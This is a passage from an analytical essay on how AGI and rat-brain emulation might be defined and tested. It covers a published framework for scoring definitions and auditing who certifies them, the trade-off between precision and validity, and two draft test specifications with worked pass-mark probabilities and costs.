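None of the five definitions gets a high mark for stability. Aguilera Briones marks Chollet's down because ARC Prize replaced its first set of puzzles with a harder one. ARC Prize made the change openly, but scores on the two sets aren't comparable. A target defined only afterwards is worse, because almost any result could be said to meet it. OpenAI aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist,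 Jakub Pachocki, planned to "define what that means" when the time came.

Besides marking each definition, Aguilera Briones audits the institution behind it, recording who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. According to the audit, an AI company wrote the definition in OpenAI's Charter and could gain from announcing AGI (by attracting investment) or from denying it (by avoiding regulation). Nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets the definition, there is no appeal, and any revision is internal. An interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition wrong, and Aguilera Briones doesn't score the audit.

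The parts of the audit can vary independently. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a log of policy changes and says it aims for outside review. The October 2025 panel went further than either company on certification, but the contract was private and the public had no way to appeal.

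The framework's main weakness is that Aguilera Briones gave all the marks himself. He has published his rules so that others can try to reproduce the marks, but no one has tested them independently. He also discloses that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his approach.

Some of the marks look open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues get a high mark for testability, but they accept that two graders may give the same system different scores. Chollet's high mark is for the ARC puzzles, not for the definition of AGI that ARC Prize bases on his idea, which covers any skill a human can acquire and would be much harder to test. Two careful readers could apply the published rules and disagree about whether both marks should be "high" or "partial" without either obviously making a mistake.

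The five criteria also don't directly address some of the nine points, including the success rate, the cost and what counts as part of the system. A definition could score high on all five, and Astra could still pass it with one harness and fail it with another.

### Exact tests and faithful descriptions

Psychologists call a test *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. The $100 billion threshold is fairly precise but hardly valid. ARC Prize's definition of AGI is more valid, since many people would accept it as a description of general intelligence, but it is less precise. There is no complete list of human skills, so nobody could finish testing a system against the definition.

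Making a test more exact can also make it less valid, because developers can prepare for exactly what it contains. If driving candidates knew that the test always used the same five streets, some would learn those streets and still be dangerous on others. But if a test is vague, whoever applies it can choose the reading that suits them.

One way to limit both problems is to specify the procedure exactly but not the questions. Testers can announce how they will draw the tasks, how many they will use and the pass mark, while keeping the tasks secret until the system is frozen. Outsiders have to trust the testers during the test, but the testers can publish everything afterwards.

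Another way is to specify exactly who decides. Universities award doctorates for a vaguely defined "original contribution to knowledge", but they specify how many examiners there are, who may not serve and what a failed candidate can do next. This works only if different examiners would usually agree, which we can measure by giving the same cases to separate panels. If two panels agreed on 95 of 100 pass-or-fail cases, a vague standard would be good enough for most purposes. Agreement on 60 would be only slightly better than the 50 expected if each panel decided by tossing a coin.

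### Two drafts

The next table fills in all nine points for AGI and for an emulation of a rat's brain. Other choices would be reasonable, and the numbers are stipulations.

| Point | AGI | Rat-brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 tasks that people can do at a computer, in ten groups of 200. Nine groups come from paid work in 2025. The tenth is learning something new and using it a month later | 100 experiments: 50 on normal activity and behaviour, such as sleeping, foraging and learning a maze, and 50 in which researchers silence or activate chosen neurons |
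| All, most or a sample | A random sample of tasks; the system must pass every group | The model must pass both sets of 50 |
| Comparison group | Five people with at least three years' experience in the job, or five adults with secondary education for the learning tasks; a task counts only if four of the five succeed | 50 healthy adult rats of one strain |
| Success rate | 75% of the tasks in each group, where success is work that graders accept without corrections, not knowing who did it | 40 experiments in each set, where success is a result within the range of the middle 90% of rats |
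| Cost, time and tools | Any cost, which testers publish; up to twice the median person's time; the same software and internet access; no human help | Any cost and any speed; no access to data from the 50 test rats |
| Where the system ends | Everything the developer supplies as one product, including its harness and memory, frozen before testers choose the tasks | A brain model with at least 95% of the neurons and wiring from scans of real rats, joined to a virtual body that can't produce the behaviour alone |
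| Feasibility or use | Feasibility, shown in the test; nobody has to adopt the system | A completed run, not a design or an estimate |
| Who judges | Seven experts with no financial interest, appointed by a public standards body; the developer or a regulator can request the test | Three laboratories that didn't build the model and do the animal experiments after receiving its predictions |
| Faulty tests | Judges remove bad tasks before they see any scores; if more than 5% of a group is bad, they repeat the group with new tasks | Judges drop an experiment if a second laboratory can't reproduce the rats' result; if they drop more than ten, they repeat the test |

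The pass mark of 75% for AGI allows for luck. People succeed at these tasks about 80% of the time or more, so 80% might seem the natural choice. But consider a system with a true success rate of exactly 80% in every group. With a pass mark of 80%, it would have about a 54% chance of passing each group of 200 tasks, and the chance of passing all ten would be

$$0.54^{10} \approx 0.2\%$$

assuming that results on different tasks are independent. With a pass mark of 75%, its chance of passing all ten rises to about 70%. The lower mark doesn't let many weak systems through. A system with a true rate of 70% in just one group would pass that group only about 7% of the time. The requirement to pass *every* group also prevents a system from making up for poor learning with excellent accounting.

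The test would be expensive but affordable. If five people did each of 2,000 tasks, and a task took eight hours on average, the work would total 80,000 hours. At $60 an hour, this comes to $4.8 million.

The AGI draft leaves out all physical work. It also leaves out most exceptional work, because it counts only tasks that four in five experienced people can do. A system could pass without being able to prove a new theorem or write a good novel. The draft also omits projects that last for years, where memory and judgement might matter most. Because it treats everything in the product as the system, a developer could pass with thousands of narrow programs and another program that picks one for each task. The learning tasks make that harder, since nobody could build a program in advance for an unknown skill, but someone who thinks AGI must be a single mind would want a stricter definition of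 the system. Someone who follows Chollet would object that the draft ignores how much training the system needed before the test.

Comparing the model with real rats sets a realistic standard. A typical rat would fall outside the middle 90% in about five of the 50 experiments, so requiring the model to fall within that range in all 50 would exclude most real rats. The experiments on silenced neurons are meant to distinguish an emulation from a simulation. The condition on the body addresses the objection to Eon's virtual fly, which was that separate control software moved its legs.

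The emulation draft's 95% threshold for neurons comes from the 2025 minimum. In a rat, the remaining 5% is more than ten million neurons, so a model could meet the threshold and still omit some small regions entirely. The maze experiments would probably show if a model lacked a hippocampus, which rats need to navigate, but a region that matters only in rare situations could be missing without affecting any of the 100 results. Researchers also can't yet control single neurons deep in a living brain with much precision, so the experiments would test the model best near the brain's surface.

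A model could pass this test without copying any particular rat or its memories, since the draft compares it with a range of animals. The draft doesn't cover ageing, illness or the effects of most drugs, so a company that wanted to replace rats in drug trials would need more experiments. None of the 100 results would settle whether the model has experiences.
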